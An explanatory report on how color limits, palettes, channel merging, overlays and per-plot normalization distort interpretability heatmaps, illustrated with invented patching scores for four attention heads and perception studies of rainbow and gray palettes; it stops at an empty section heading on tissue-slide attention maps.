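# How Color Scales and Normalization in Interpretability Figures Mislead Researchers

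## From scores to colors: how an interpretability heatmap is made

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods mostly assign a number to each pixel of a photograph, word of a prompt, or internal component of a language model. A small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels and a large language model can have thousands of components, so researchers seldom read the numbers one by one. They draw a heatmap, a picture in which the color of each cell represents a number, and look for the cells that stand out.

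Here, a *score* is the number an interpretability method assigns to a pixel, word, component or layer, before any display step. Turning scores into a picture requires several choices, and plotting software has default settings for most of them, which apply unless someone changes them. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classifies explanations separately by how a method derives them and by what they look like. The same separation helps with heatmaps, because a researcher can change the picture a great deal without changing any score.

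### What researchers plot

An *attribution* is a score for how much an input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to a model's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines these scores relative to a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image. An input with $n$ features has $n$ scores, one for each feature. A *saliency map* is an image that shows each pixel's attribution as a color or brightness. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for this kind of image, including "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map".

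*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes one of the earliest methods, which takes the gradient of the class score (the network's raw output for "dog", say) with respect to each pixel. The gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. It misses features whose effect has leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0 and the only input gets a score of 0.

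Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example this gives 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so the scores have the same unit as the output. If $F$ is a probability, an attribution of 0.2 accounts for 20 percentage points of the change in output, but readers can't read that value off a heatmap with no color bar.

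*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce stacks of small grids called feature maps. The method weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative totals to zero. For the last convolutional layers of the networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 scores for a whole photograph.

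Language-model researchers also plot two other quantities, the first of which is the *attention weight*. Current language models are transformers, which pass text through a series of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, components that move information between word positions. An attention weight is one position's share of what a head moves into another position. In the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the head multiplies a "query" vector from the receiving position with a "key" vector from each source position and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. It then applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one. A large weight does not establish that the head affected the answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two equally selective heads in the first layer of a transformer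 for tabular data, only one of which had a large effect when disabled.

*Activation patching* is an intervention that measures a component's effect by copying its activation (what it computes on a given input) from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every head gives a grid of effects, with layers along one side and heads along the other.

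Researchers usually measure this movement with the *logit difference*, the model's raw pre-probability score for one answer minus its score for another. If a prompt describes John and Mary going shopping and stops just as John hands the milk to someone, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most. They also caution that the difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell.

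The usual next step, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes as standard, turns the logit difference (LD) into a fraction. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) computes it for each layer and position and averages over 200 pairs of inputs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The clean input is the one whose answer the researcher tries to restore, and the corrupted input differs from it in some key fact. An effect of 0 means the patch restored nothing, 1 means it restored the full difference, and a negative effect means the output moved further from the clean answer. The division above changes what the score measures. Researchers call it normalization, but they also use that word for a step in drawing the heatmap, described below, that changes only the score's color.

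### The display pipeline

A color image has red, green and blue values at each pixel, so a pixel-level method returns three scores per pixel, but the heatmap shows only one. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier et al., 2024) compares four ways of merging the three scores: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value, and the root mean square. The last two discard the sign of the scores.

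Suppose a pixel's three color channels have scores of +0.5, −0.5 and 0. Captum, Meta's attribution library, sums the channels first, which gives 0. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude, which gives 0.5. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) follows *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on reducing noise in saliency maps, and sums the absolute values, which gives 1. The same pixel can therefore be blank or prominent depending on how the channels are combined, even with the same color scale. Text raises the same problem because a model represents each word as a vector with many entries, each of which can have its own attribution.

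**Keeping or dropping the sign.** A positive attribution means that a feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered it. Captum can show positive scores only, negative scores only, both, or absolute values, which is the default. An *absolute-value display* is drawn after the signs are removed. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* page gives positive scores only as the default, so two tools left on their defaults can draw different pictures from the same attributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows the same maps in both absolute-value and signed displays. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero before the map is displayed, so display settings cannot restore them. Attention weights are never negative, so taking absolute values does not change them.

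**Choosing color limits.** The *color limits* are the lowest and highest scores that receive distinct colors. They enter the formula at the center of the pipeline:

$$c = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{s - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $s$ is the score, after any merging of channels or removal of signs, and low and high are the color limits. Subtracting low and then dividing by high − low maps the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to 1. The clip function replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. The result, $c$, is a position along the palette. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) describes the limits equivalently by their midpoint, which is the score that receives the middle color, and the distance between them, which is the range of scores the palette covers. Moving the midpoint works much like adjusting brightness,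 and changing the distance works much like adjusting contrast.

The formula doesn't set the values of low and high. Matplotlib, the Python plotting library, uses the minimum and maximum of the data unless the user supplies other values. The attribution library Zennit does the same for each image, according to its guide *Visualizing Results*. *SmoothGrad* sets the upper limit at the 99th percentile of the scores. Captum adds up the absolute scores, starting with the smallest, and sets the limit at the score where the running total reaches 98 percent of their sum. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also uses percentiles, but computes them over a set of maps together.

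*Per-plot normalization* sets each plot's limits from that plot's own scores, while *shared limits* are one pair used for every plot under comparison. Published figures do not always come with enough information to tell which limits apply. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the original saliency paper did not disclose its normalization method.

Clipping gives every score beyond a limit the color at that end of the scale. In an example from Matplotlib's documentation, limits of −1 and 1 turn the scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The developers warn that the clipped values "become indistinguishable from regular boundary values". Researchers clip because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of a saliency map almost blank.

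**Looking up a color.** The palette assigns a color to each value of $c$. A *sequential palette* runs in one direction, from low to high. A *diverging palette* joins two color ramps at a neutral middle color, which usually stands for zero. Because the lookup is separate from the scores, Zennit lets users replace the palette of a saved heatmap without changing the stored values. Colors also have no fixed meaning. In the opening figure of Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks a high score for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks the evidence for the class in neighboring panels from a different method.

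**Overlaying.** The colors are usually drawn over the image or text being explained. Captum converts the photograph to grayscale and draws the heatmap over it at half opacity by default, so the same score looks darker over a shadow than over snow. It adds a color bar only if the user asks for one. Grad-CAM's coarse grid of 196 scores must first be stretched to the size of the photograph, and interpolation between the scores gives the colored regions their smooth outlines.

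For text, Captum shades the background of each word green for positive scores and red for negative ones, with fixed limits of −1 and 1. A word at +1 gets a lightness of 50 percent and a word at −1 gets 60 percent, so negative words look somewhat paler than positive words of equal strength.

### Four heads and two prompts

The sections below apply these steps to one set of invented scores, the patching effects of four attention heads on two prompts. Each score is a fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean logit differences.

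| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Prompt B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

On prompt A, patching Head 1 restores 80 percent of the gap, eight times as much as patching Head 2. Patching Head 4 moves the output away from the clean answer by 30 percent of the gap, the second-largest effect in the row by magnitude. On prompt B the heads come in the same order, but none of the four does much on its own. The largest effect is Head 1's 4 percent, a twentieth of its effect on prompt A and less than Head 3's effect there.

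The word "single" matters in that summary because two heads can each score near zero on prompt B and still be essential together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which two components must both carry clean activations before the output recovers, so patching either one alone does nothing. The table also has no measure of spread, so we can't tell whether the difference between 0.02 and 0.01 is more than noise.

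### Three sources of error

A researcher can draw a false conclusion from a heatmap because of an error in the method, the display or their own perception. The method may compute the wrong score, as the plain gradient does when it assigns zero to a network's only input, and changing the palette can't correct that. The display may distort correct scores, for instance by giving 1 and 2 the same color. Or the researcher may misread an accurate display, perhaps by seeing a sharp boundary where the scores rise evenly.

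Scoring errors are hard to establish because nobody has a list of true attributions to check against. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of could not separate faults of the attribution method from faults of the model or side effects of altering the data. Randomization tests, which compare explanations from a trained model with those from a randomized one, are a later attempt at the problem. Anyone with the scores, the limits and the palette can find display errors by calculating which differences the picture enlarges, shrinks or removes. Finding reading errors requires experiments on people. This report covers display and reading errors, and discusses scoring errors only where a dispute over a method is also about how to draw or compare its maps.

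## How people read color as quantity

The palette turns a position between 0 and 1 into a color, and readers have to convert the color back to a score. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how well people do this. Nearly all of their experiments used maps, medical images or artificial data, so applying the results to interpretability figures takes some care.

### Lightness carries order and detail

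Lightness is how light or dark a color looks, hue is what we name when we call it red or green, and saturation is how far it is from gray. People can sort grays from dark to light without instructions, and saturation also has an order, from gray to vivid. Hue has no such order. Reda points out in *Rainbow Colormaps* that nobody can tell without the legend whether green comes before or after blue. Kovesi (2015), in *Good Colour Maps*, cites earlier work which concluded that lightness and saturation are good candidates for showing magnitude and that palettes based on hue do poorly.

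Lightness matters more as the cells get smaller, because the eye resolves fine patterns of light and dark better than equally fine patterns of red and green or blue and yellow. Kovesi reports that people lose much of their ability to tell colors apart below half a degree of visual angle, and that someone with normal vision becomes partly color-blind below about 0.3 degrees. At a viewing distance of 600 mm, 0.3 degrees is about 3 mm. A heatmap printed 80 mm wide with 32 attention heads to a row has cells 2.5 mm wide, and the pixels of a saliency map are far smaller. At that size, readers have to rely mostly on lightness to compare neighboring cells.

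### Perceptual uniformity

*Perceptual uniformity* is the property that equal steps in the data look like equal steps in color. To check a palette for it, we need a measure of how different two colors look. The usual starting point is CIELAB, a system that gives each color three coordinates: $L$ for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), $a$ for the range from green to red, and $b$ for the range from blue to yellow. The simplest measure of color difference is the straight-line distance between two colors:

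$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

A later formula, CIEDE2000, adds corrections to this. Either one lets us calculate how fast the color changes at each point $t_i$ along the palette, which Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, write as

$$v(t_i) = \frac{\Delta E(t_i, t_{i-1})}{t_i - t_{i-1}}$$

A uniform palette has the same speed $v$ everywhere, so the variance of $v$ measures how far a palette is from uniform. The average of $v$, called discriminative power, is high when the palette passes through many colors that people can tell apart.

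The *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change that people detect with some chosen reliability. In a university lecture on visualization, Koop (2022) sets that reliability at 50% and equates one just-noticeable difference with one CIELAB unit. Bujack, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, use about 2.9 CIEDE2000 units. Neither number can be safely applied to heatmap cells, which are usually small and surrounded by other cells, because the color-difference formulas come from experiments in which people compared large, isolated patches.

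Kovesi concludes that a palette for fine structure should have equal steps in lightness, even if those steps are unequal in $\Delta E$. To illustrate, he built two palettes from the same path through CIELAB, one with equal steps in $\Delta E$ and the other with equal steps in $L$ alone. On a test pattern of fine ripples, the first palette showed the ripples clearly in one half of the range and only faintly in the other, while the second showed them evenly throughout. Readers can check this by comparing the two pictures, but he did not test the palettes on a group of subjects.

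Uniformity also helps only over the part of the palette that the scores cover. Duan and colleagues found that the ranking of palettes by discriminative power changed substantially when most values fell in a narrow range, as they do in a saliency map with a few strong pixels and thousands of weak ones.

### What jet does to the scale

Jet is a rainbow palette that runs from dark blue through cyan, yellow and red to dark red. Converting its main colors to CIELAB gives these lightness values:

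| Position on the palette | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | dark blue | blue | cyan | yellow | red | dark red |
| Lightness | 13 | 32 | 91 | 97 | 53 | 25 |

Lightness rises by 59 units over the quarter of the scale from blue to cyan, but by only 6 over the next quarter, from cyan to yellow. It falls again past yellow, so two quite different scores can have the same lightness. With color limits of 0 and 1, Head 1's score of 0.80 on prompt A gets a lightness of about 59. A head with a score of 0.25 would get about 55, and the two would look nearly the same in a black-and-white printout.

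The turning point at yellow can also produce an edge that isn't in the data. If scores rise steadily across an image from 0.5 to 0.75, the lightness rises and then drops, which leaves a bright yellow band where the scores have no ridge. Kovesi finds false features of this kind at cyan, yellow and red in a typical rainbow palette. He also finds a flat spot in the green stretch, where the color hardly changes. He writes that flat spots in commercial palettes can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data range.

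Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, want scientists to stop using palettes like jet. They add up the color differences along jet and compare the running total with the straight line that a uniform palette would give. The largest gap exceeds 7 percent of the displayed range. Yellow, the brightest color, attracts the eye most, although it sits at neither an end nor the middle of the scale. They also object that many people with a color-vision deficiency, which they estimate affects 8 percent of men and 0.5 percent of women, cannot use a palette that pairs red and green of similar lightness.

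The 7 percent is a property of the palette, calculated from a color-difference formula. It doesn't measure whether people draw worse conclusions from a jet picture, which depends on what they are looking for.

### Finding diseased arteries

*Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (Borkin, Gajos, Peters and colleagues, 2011) tested the rainbow palette on a medical task. Twenty-one Harvard medical students looked at images of simulated blood flow in real patients' coronary arteries and tried to mark every region of low shear stress, a sign of early disease. Each student saw both flat diagrams and 3D models, but in only one palette, either the rainbow or a diverging palette from red through white to black. Specialists in cardiovascular imaging prepared the answer key.

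Students using the rainbow palette missed 38 percent of the diseased regions in the flat diagrams and 61 percent in the 3D models. Those using the red-to-black palette missed 9 percent and about 29 percent. There were only six false alarms across both palettes. The rainbow group finished the flat diagrams faster, averaging 47 seconds against 65. It also rated its own performance no lower than the other group did, which suggests that these students didn't realize how many regions they had missed.

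The effect is strikingly large for such a small study, but the two palettes differed in more than uniformity. The red-to-black palette used red for low stress, which students were searching for, whereas the standard medical rainbow uses red for high values. Doctors the team interviewed beforehand had noticed this and suggested reversing the rainbow. Nobody tested the reversed version, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using the most eye-catching color for low stress. A researcher who scans a jet heatmap for heads with strongly negative scores faces a similar problem to the rainbow group, because jet shows the lowest scores in dark blue.

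### Tasks that favor colorful palettes

In *Rainbows Revisited*, Reda and Szafir (2020) showed 180 people four color-coded fields at a time. Three came from one random process and the fourth from a slightly different one, and participants had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Participants were right 69.1 percent of the time with rainbow palettes, 67.4 percent with multi-hue palettes such as viridis (dark purple to bright yellow), 66.2 percent with diverging palettes and 63.3 percent with shades of a single hue. The number of distinctly nameable colors in a palette predicted accuracy well. A plausible reason is that people can compare the size and number of red or green patches at a glance.

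A second experiment, with 60 people, tested whether a rainbow's false edges also make people report differences that don't exist. Half of the trials had no odd one out, and participants could say so. The rainbow did not raise the rate of false alarms. This is good evidence about comparing several pictures, but Reda and Szafir acknowledge that someone studying a single picture might still mistake a color boundary for a real one.

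Reda later found a drawback to the colorful palettes. Each trial showed six fields, two of them odd. One differed in its overall layout and the other in the arrangement of some small, faint shapes. Reda had used a pilot study to make the two equally easy to spot in viridis. With jet, people overwhelmingly picked the field with the different layout. With a plain blue palette, they picked the two about equally often but found fewer odd fields overall. So a rainbow palette may suit a researcher comparing the general pattern of two heatmaps, but it is a poor choice for checking whether one head differs slightly from its neighbors.

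Gray also works badly for judging averages. Mateevitsi, Papka and Reda (2024), in *Science in a Blink*, showed 150 people two fields for 1.5 seconds and asked which had the higher mean or, in a second group, the greater variance. Viridis and a blue-red palette beat gray on both questions, while jet beat it only on variance. When asked how they judged the mean, participants mostly described looking at the color at the top of the scale, and only about a fifth of their answers mentioned brightness. Many saliency maps have a few prominent peaks and low values elsewhere, and the experimenters warn that people could therefore overestimate the mean of such a field.

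Average error can also hide a bias. In *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps on Ensembles of DMRI* (2018), a study of brain-imaging displays, people estimated averages from colored tubes. A rainbow scale of constant lightness did not increase their average error, but it biased their estimates upward. The paper advises against using it for this task.

Gray's worst result comes from a test without human readers. Bujack and colleagues wrote a program that reconstructs elevations from a color-coded terrain map by matching each pixel to the legend. It divides the palette into bins one just-noticeable difference wide and assigns each pixel the middle value of its bin. A uniform gray palette scored poorly, and a many-colored one called gist_ncar scored best. Among palettes that keep their colors in order, the procedure favors longer ones because they have more bins and allow finer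 readings. A palette 100 units long has about 34 bins of 2.9 units, while one 500 units long has about 172. But the program reads the color of a single pixel perfectly, which people cannot do. The result concerns looking up values in a legend, and Bujack and colleagues present the program as a first step toward a model of human perception.

*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* describes avoiding the rainbow as "dogma" among visualization researchers. These experiments give some reason to relax that rule, but less reason to go back to jet. When people had to find the odd one out, multi-hue palettes came within two percentage points of the rainbows, and viridis also rises steadily in lightness, which is needed to show fine detail.

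### The expectation that darker means more

People expect a particular end of a heatmap's palette to mean high values. The best documented of these expectations is the *dark-is-more bias*, the expectation that darker colors stand for larger amounts. Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026), in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, tested what happens when a figure violates this expectation while the reader is also doing another task. Participants saw grids in shades of blue on a white background and said which side had the greater values. The legend sometimes assigned "greater" to the dark end and sometimes to the light end. Half the participants also had to watch a stream of phone messages and "like" those that mentioned a pet.

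In the first experiment, 167 people had no time limit, and correct answers came about 170 milliseconds sooner when dark meant more. Distraction increased the legend's effect only on accuracy. People who did only the heatmap task made about as many errors either way, but for those who also watched the messages, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high when dark meant more. In the second experiment, 117 people had 1.75 seconds per grid. The dark-is-more legend reduced errors with or without the messages, and distraction increased the legend's effect only on how often people failed to answer in time.

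All of these participants had a legend, whereas a reader of a heatmap without a color bar can rely only on the expectation. Viridis, Matplotlib's default palette, gives the highest scores its lightest color, which conflicts with the dark-is-more bias on a white page. How much this hinders readers is unclear, because the experiments used only blues and other expectations may counteract this bias. Kim and colleagues list several, including the expectations that hotspots and more opaque colors represent larger quantities.

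### Neighboring cells

A gray square looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. Because of this effect, called *simultaneous contrast*, a cell's apparent score depends partly on the cells around it. In a heatmap of prompt A where darker means higher, Head 2 (0.10) looks paler beside Head 1 (0.80) than it would beside heads with scores near zero, even though the software gives it the same color in both cases. For this reason, Kovesi considers it "difficult" to read values accurately from color and thinks designers can hope to convey only rough magnitudes.

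An early experiment by Colin Ware, which Reda and Szafir summarize, found that palettes whose lightness goes up and down, such as rainbows, reduced contrast errors and helped people estimate values. With a gray palette, any shift in apparent lightness changes the apparent score, but readers can still recognize a green that looks slightly too light. *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps*, by Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi, confirmed the rainbow's advantage and also found that the best palette depends largely on how finely the data vary across the picture. Ware advised using gray to show shapes and a rainbow for reading values against a key. For both at once, he suggested a palette that gets steadily lighter while it cycles through several hues.

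### Color laid over a photograph

When software draws a heatmap translucently over a photograph, each pixel on the screen is a mixture:

$$d = \alpha p + (1 - \alpha) g$$

Here $p$ is the palette color, $g$ is the photograph and $\alpha$ is the opacity of the heatmap, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The reader sees $d$ and wants to know $p$, but $g$ varies from pixel to pixel.

Suppose the opacity is 0.5, as in Captum's default, and the palette runs from white for a score of 0 to black for a score of 1. Over bright snow ($g = 0.9$), a pixel with a score of 0.6 has a palette value of 0.4 and appears at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. Over a dark shadow ($g = 0.1$), a pixel with a score of 0 appears at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which is darker even though the pixel contributed nothing. At this opacity, the photograph can change the brightness of the picture as much as the scores can. Raising the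 opacity to 0.8 cuts the photograph's influence to a quarter of the palette's but makes the photograph hard to recognize. Bujack and colleagues note that designers have no agreed rule for how transparent to make an element.

The photograph's edges also show through the heatmap. If a dog stands against a pale wall, its outline is visible in the blended image even if the scores do not change there, so the heatmap can seem to follow the dog more closely than it does.

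Blending a color map with a gray photograph preserves hue better than lightness. The photograph adds equal amounts to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so the differences between them shrink but keep their proportions. This is a good reason to use colorful palettes in overlays. Light and shadow also alter the colors of data drawn over shaded terrain, and when Bujack and colleagues ran their program on shaded terrain, matching by hue alone worked best. Kovesi likewise recommends considering constant-lightness palettes for data drawn over shaded relief, although he shows that fine ripples almost disappear when these palettes are used without the shading. That loss matters little for the broad, smooth regions of a Grad-CAM map, but a pixel-level saliency map consists almost entirely of fine detail, so a constant-lightness overlay would remove much of what the reader needs to see.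 Over a color photograph, hue loses its advantage too, because a red area could come from the score or from the red paint on a car.

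## Scaling each plot to its own range

Most plotting software sets each plot's color limits from the scores in that plot. The same red can therefore represent a score of 0.80 in one panel of a figure and 0.04 in another.

Software usually applies one of two rules. *Min-max normalization* uses the lowest and highest scores, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, as the color limits. *Maximum normalization* divides every score by the largest magnitude among them:

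$$c = \frac{s}{\max |s|}$$

It keeps a score of 0 at 0, and negative scores stay negative, so the palette has to cover −1 to 1. The two rules agree when the lowest score is 0. Either rule can take its extremes from one plot or from a set of plots.

### The four heads under both kinds of limits

The invented patching scores run from −0.30 to 0.80 on prompt A and from −0.01 to 0.04 on prompt B. Min-max normalization gives these palette positions, first with each prompt's own limits and then with shared limits of −0.30 and 0.80:

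| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, own limits | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Prompt B, own limits | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Prompt A, shared limits | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Prompt B, shared limits | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

When each plot's color scale has its own limits, Head 1 gets the top color on both prompts, although its effect is 20 times smaller on prompt B. Worse, Head 2's effect falls from 0.10 to 0.02 while its color moves up the palette from 0.36 to 0.60, because prompt B has no strong scores to stretch the range. Someone comparing the two panels would wrongly conclude that Head 2 matters more on prompt B. Head 4 gets the bottom color on both prompts, although its score is −0.30 on prompt A and −0.01 on prompt B.

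Maximum normalization does somewhat better. It puts Head 2 at 0.50 on prompt B, which correctly reflects that Head 2 has half the effect of Head 1. But Head 2 is at 0.13 on prompt A, so its position on the color scale still rises from prompt A to prompt B while its effect falls.

Shared limits correct the comparison between prompts but make the plot of prompt B nearly useless on its own, because its four heads span less than 5 percent of the palette. On a gray palette with even steps from black to white, Heads 1 and 2 would differ by 1.8 units of lightness, which falls between the two estimates of the just-noticeable difference given earlier. Heads 2 and 3 would differ by 0.9 units, which is below both estimates.

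An almost uniform panel is useful to a researcher asking which prompt depends on these heads individually, but it makes it hard to see which head does the most on prompt B. Per-plot limits make that easier to see, but they also give a fifth of the palette to the gap between 0.02 and 0.01, which may be only noise.

With shared limits, the colors in each plot also depend on the other plots in the set. If the researcher added a third prompt with a score of 3.00, Head 1 on prompt A would drop from position 1 to position 0.33, even though its score had not changed.

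### A bright region with almost no evidence behind it

Suppose one plot has the same pattern as another, except that every score is multiplied by a positive number $a$ and shifted by $b$. Under min-max normalization, both changes cancel:

$$\frac{(as + b) - (as_{\min} + b)}{(as_{\max} + b) - (as_{\min} + b)} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

If two sets of scores differ only by a constant shift and a positive scale factor, min-max normalization produces identical pictures. Maximum normalization removes the scale factor but not the shift. Both methods therefore discard the overall strength of the scores, which also affects randomization tests that compare normalized maps.

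When each plot is scaled to its own range, an image with almost no evidence for a class can still have a bright region, because the highest-scoring cell gets the top color as long as the scores differ at all. Suppose a researcher runs Grad-CAM for the class "dog" on a photograph of a dog, and the strongest cell in the grid scores 2. On a photograph of an empty kitchen, the strongest cell might score 0.002, perhaps where a mop lies on the floor. After per-plot scaling, these two cells are the same red.

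A tutorial for ELI5, a Python library for inspecting classifiers, has a similar example. It applies Grad-CAM to several classes for a photograph containing a cat, including "mud turtle", which the tutorial labels "some nonsense". The library still draws a map for the turtle. The map for "window screen" looks noisy, and the tutorial suggests that the model may be weak at classifying window screens. That could be true, but the map is poor evidence for it. A reader would also need the class score and the map's largest value before scaling.

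A bright region for an unlikely class isn't always an artifact of scaling. The network may have detected something that resembles a turtle in one corner and stronger evidence against a turtle everywhere else. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so the map would show only the corner, even with shared limits.

### One barley kernel, four pictures

Tětková and colleagues trained networks to detect defects in barley, including pink fusarium, a fungal infection. To illustrate the choice of limits, they drew one heatmap of a single kernel four times, dividing the scores by a different number each time: the maximum of that heatmap, the maximum over a set of heatmaps, the 99th percentile of that heatmap, and the 99th percentile over the set.

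Some invented values give an idea of how much this can matter. Say the kernel's own maximum is 0.5 and its 99th percentile is 0.1, while the set has a maximum of 5 and a 99th percentile of 0.4. A pixel with a score of 0.1 then gets these positions between white and the darkest green:

| | Maximum | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| This heatmap only | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Whole set | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The same pixel can be nearly white or the darkest color in the palette, depending on the range used to scale the plot. Tětková and colleagues recommend scaling every image in a set by the same number because, they argue, scores from a single method should be comparable across images. They prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because a few extreme pixels affect it less.

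Their reasoning applies to one method at a time. They found that different explanation methods produced scores on quite different scales for the same image, so shared limits across methods would mostly show which method uses larger numbers. To average several methods, they first converted each explanation to a common distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This keeps the order of the pixels but again discards the magnitudes. That is reasonable for averaging, but it doesn't suit anyone who wants to know whether the network found much evidence at all.

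The four pictures demonstrate on one kernel that the scaling choice can change a real heatmap, which the arithmetic already implied. They don't measure how grain inspectors would read the heatmap.

### Limits for each row, head or layer

A researcher can also set limits for part of a plot. In the toy table, dividing each head's scores by its largest magnitude across the two prompts gives Head 1 positions of 1 and 0.05, and Head 3 positions of 1 and 0.20. This display is good for seeing which prompt each head matters most on, but bad for comparing heads, because on prompt A Head 3's score of 0.05 now has the same color as Head 1's score of 0.80.

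Scaling each layer separately has a similar effect. If every layer of a language model has its own color limits, every layer has at least one head in the top color, including layers where no head does anything important. The relevant computation then appears to be spread evenly through the model. With shared limits, the same scores might stand out in only two of the 32 layers.

In each case, colors are comparable only among cells that share the same limits. When the limits differ by row, a single color bar for the whole figure can show fractions of each row's maximum, but not scores.

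### What current software does

Because Matplotlib takes its default limits from the data it receives, a grid of layers and heads drawn with a single call has shared limits automatically. The problem arises when a researcher draws one grid per prompt, or one saliency map per photograph, because each call sets new limits. Adding a color bar doesn't help much, since Matplotlib connects each bar to only one image. Matplotlib's *Multiple images with one colorbar* explains that a bar can represent several images only if the user explicitly gives them all the same mapping from data to color.

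Common Grad-CAM code scales each map before passing it to a plotting function. The official Keras example, *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, does so "for visualization purpose". A copy of the scaling function from the library pytorch-grad-cam, hosted on Hugging Face, subtracts the minimum from each map, then divides by the new maximum plus 0.0000001. The small constant prevents division by zero but does not flag weak evidence. If a map's scores span 0.04, the highest still scales to 0.9999975. The highest score falls to the middle of the palette only when the range shrinks to one ten-millionth.

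The Grad-CAM code scales every map to run from 0 to 1 before plotting, so setting the same limits in Matplotlib afterward doesn't make the maps comparable. The same color can still represent different scores in different maps, even though the color bar looks like a shared scale. To compare the scores, the researcher has to save them before the code normalizes them.

By default, the medical-imaging library MONAI maps the minimum to 1 and the maximum to 0, so the strongest region gets the lowest color in the palette. With a palette like jet, that region would be dark blue. Anyone comparing a MONAI map with a Keras map in the same palette has to reverse one of them first.

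The Julia package ExplainableAI.jl offers both rules. One preset uses the minimum and maximum, and the other uses the largest magnitude and puts zero at the center of the palette. By default, the package scales each heatmap in a batch separately, so that none depends on the others. An option called `process_batch` scales them together, and the developers suggest it for comparing evidence for one fixed class. Their example shows the evidence for the digit 6 in 25 images of handwritten digits, most of which are not 6s. With the default setting, the heatmaps for those other digits would still each use the palette's full range.

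Both defaults are defensible. Scaling a batch together would surprise a user who adds one image and sees the rest change color, while scaling each image separately could badly mislead a user who scrolls through the batch. But a reader can't tell from the finished picture which setting produced it.

Captum at least warns the user when it is about to divide by a number smaller in magnitude than 0.00001. It tells them that the attributions are probably all close to zero and that the picture may be misleading, but it still draws the picture. The threshold is far too low to trigger the warning for prompt B, whose largest score is 4,000 times higher. No fixed threshold would work for every score, because 0.00001 may be trivial for a logit difference and ordinary for an attention weight spread over 100,000 image patches.

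### Attention maps of tissue slides

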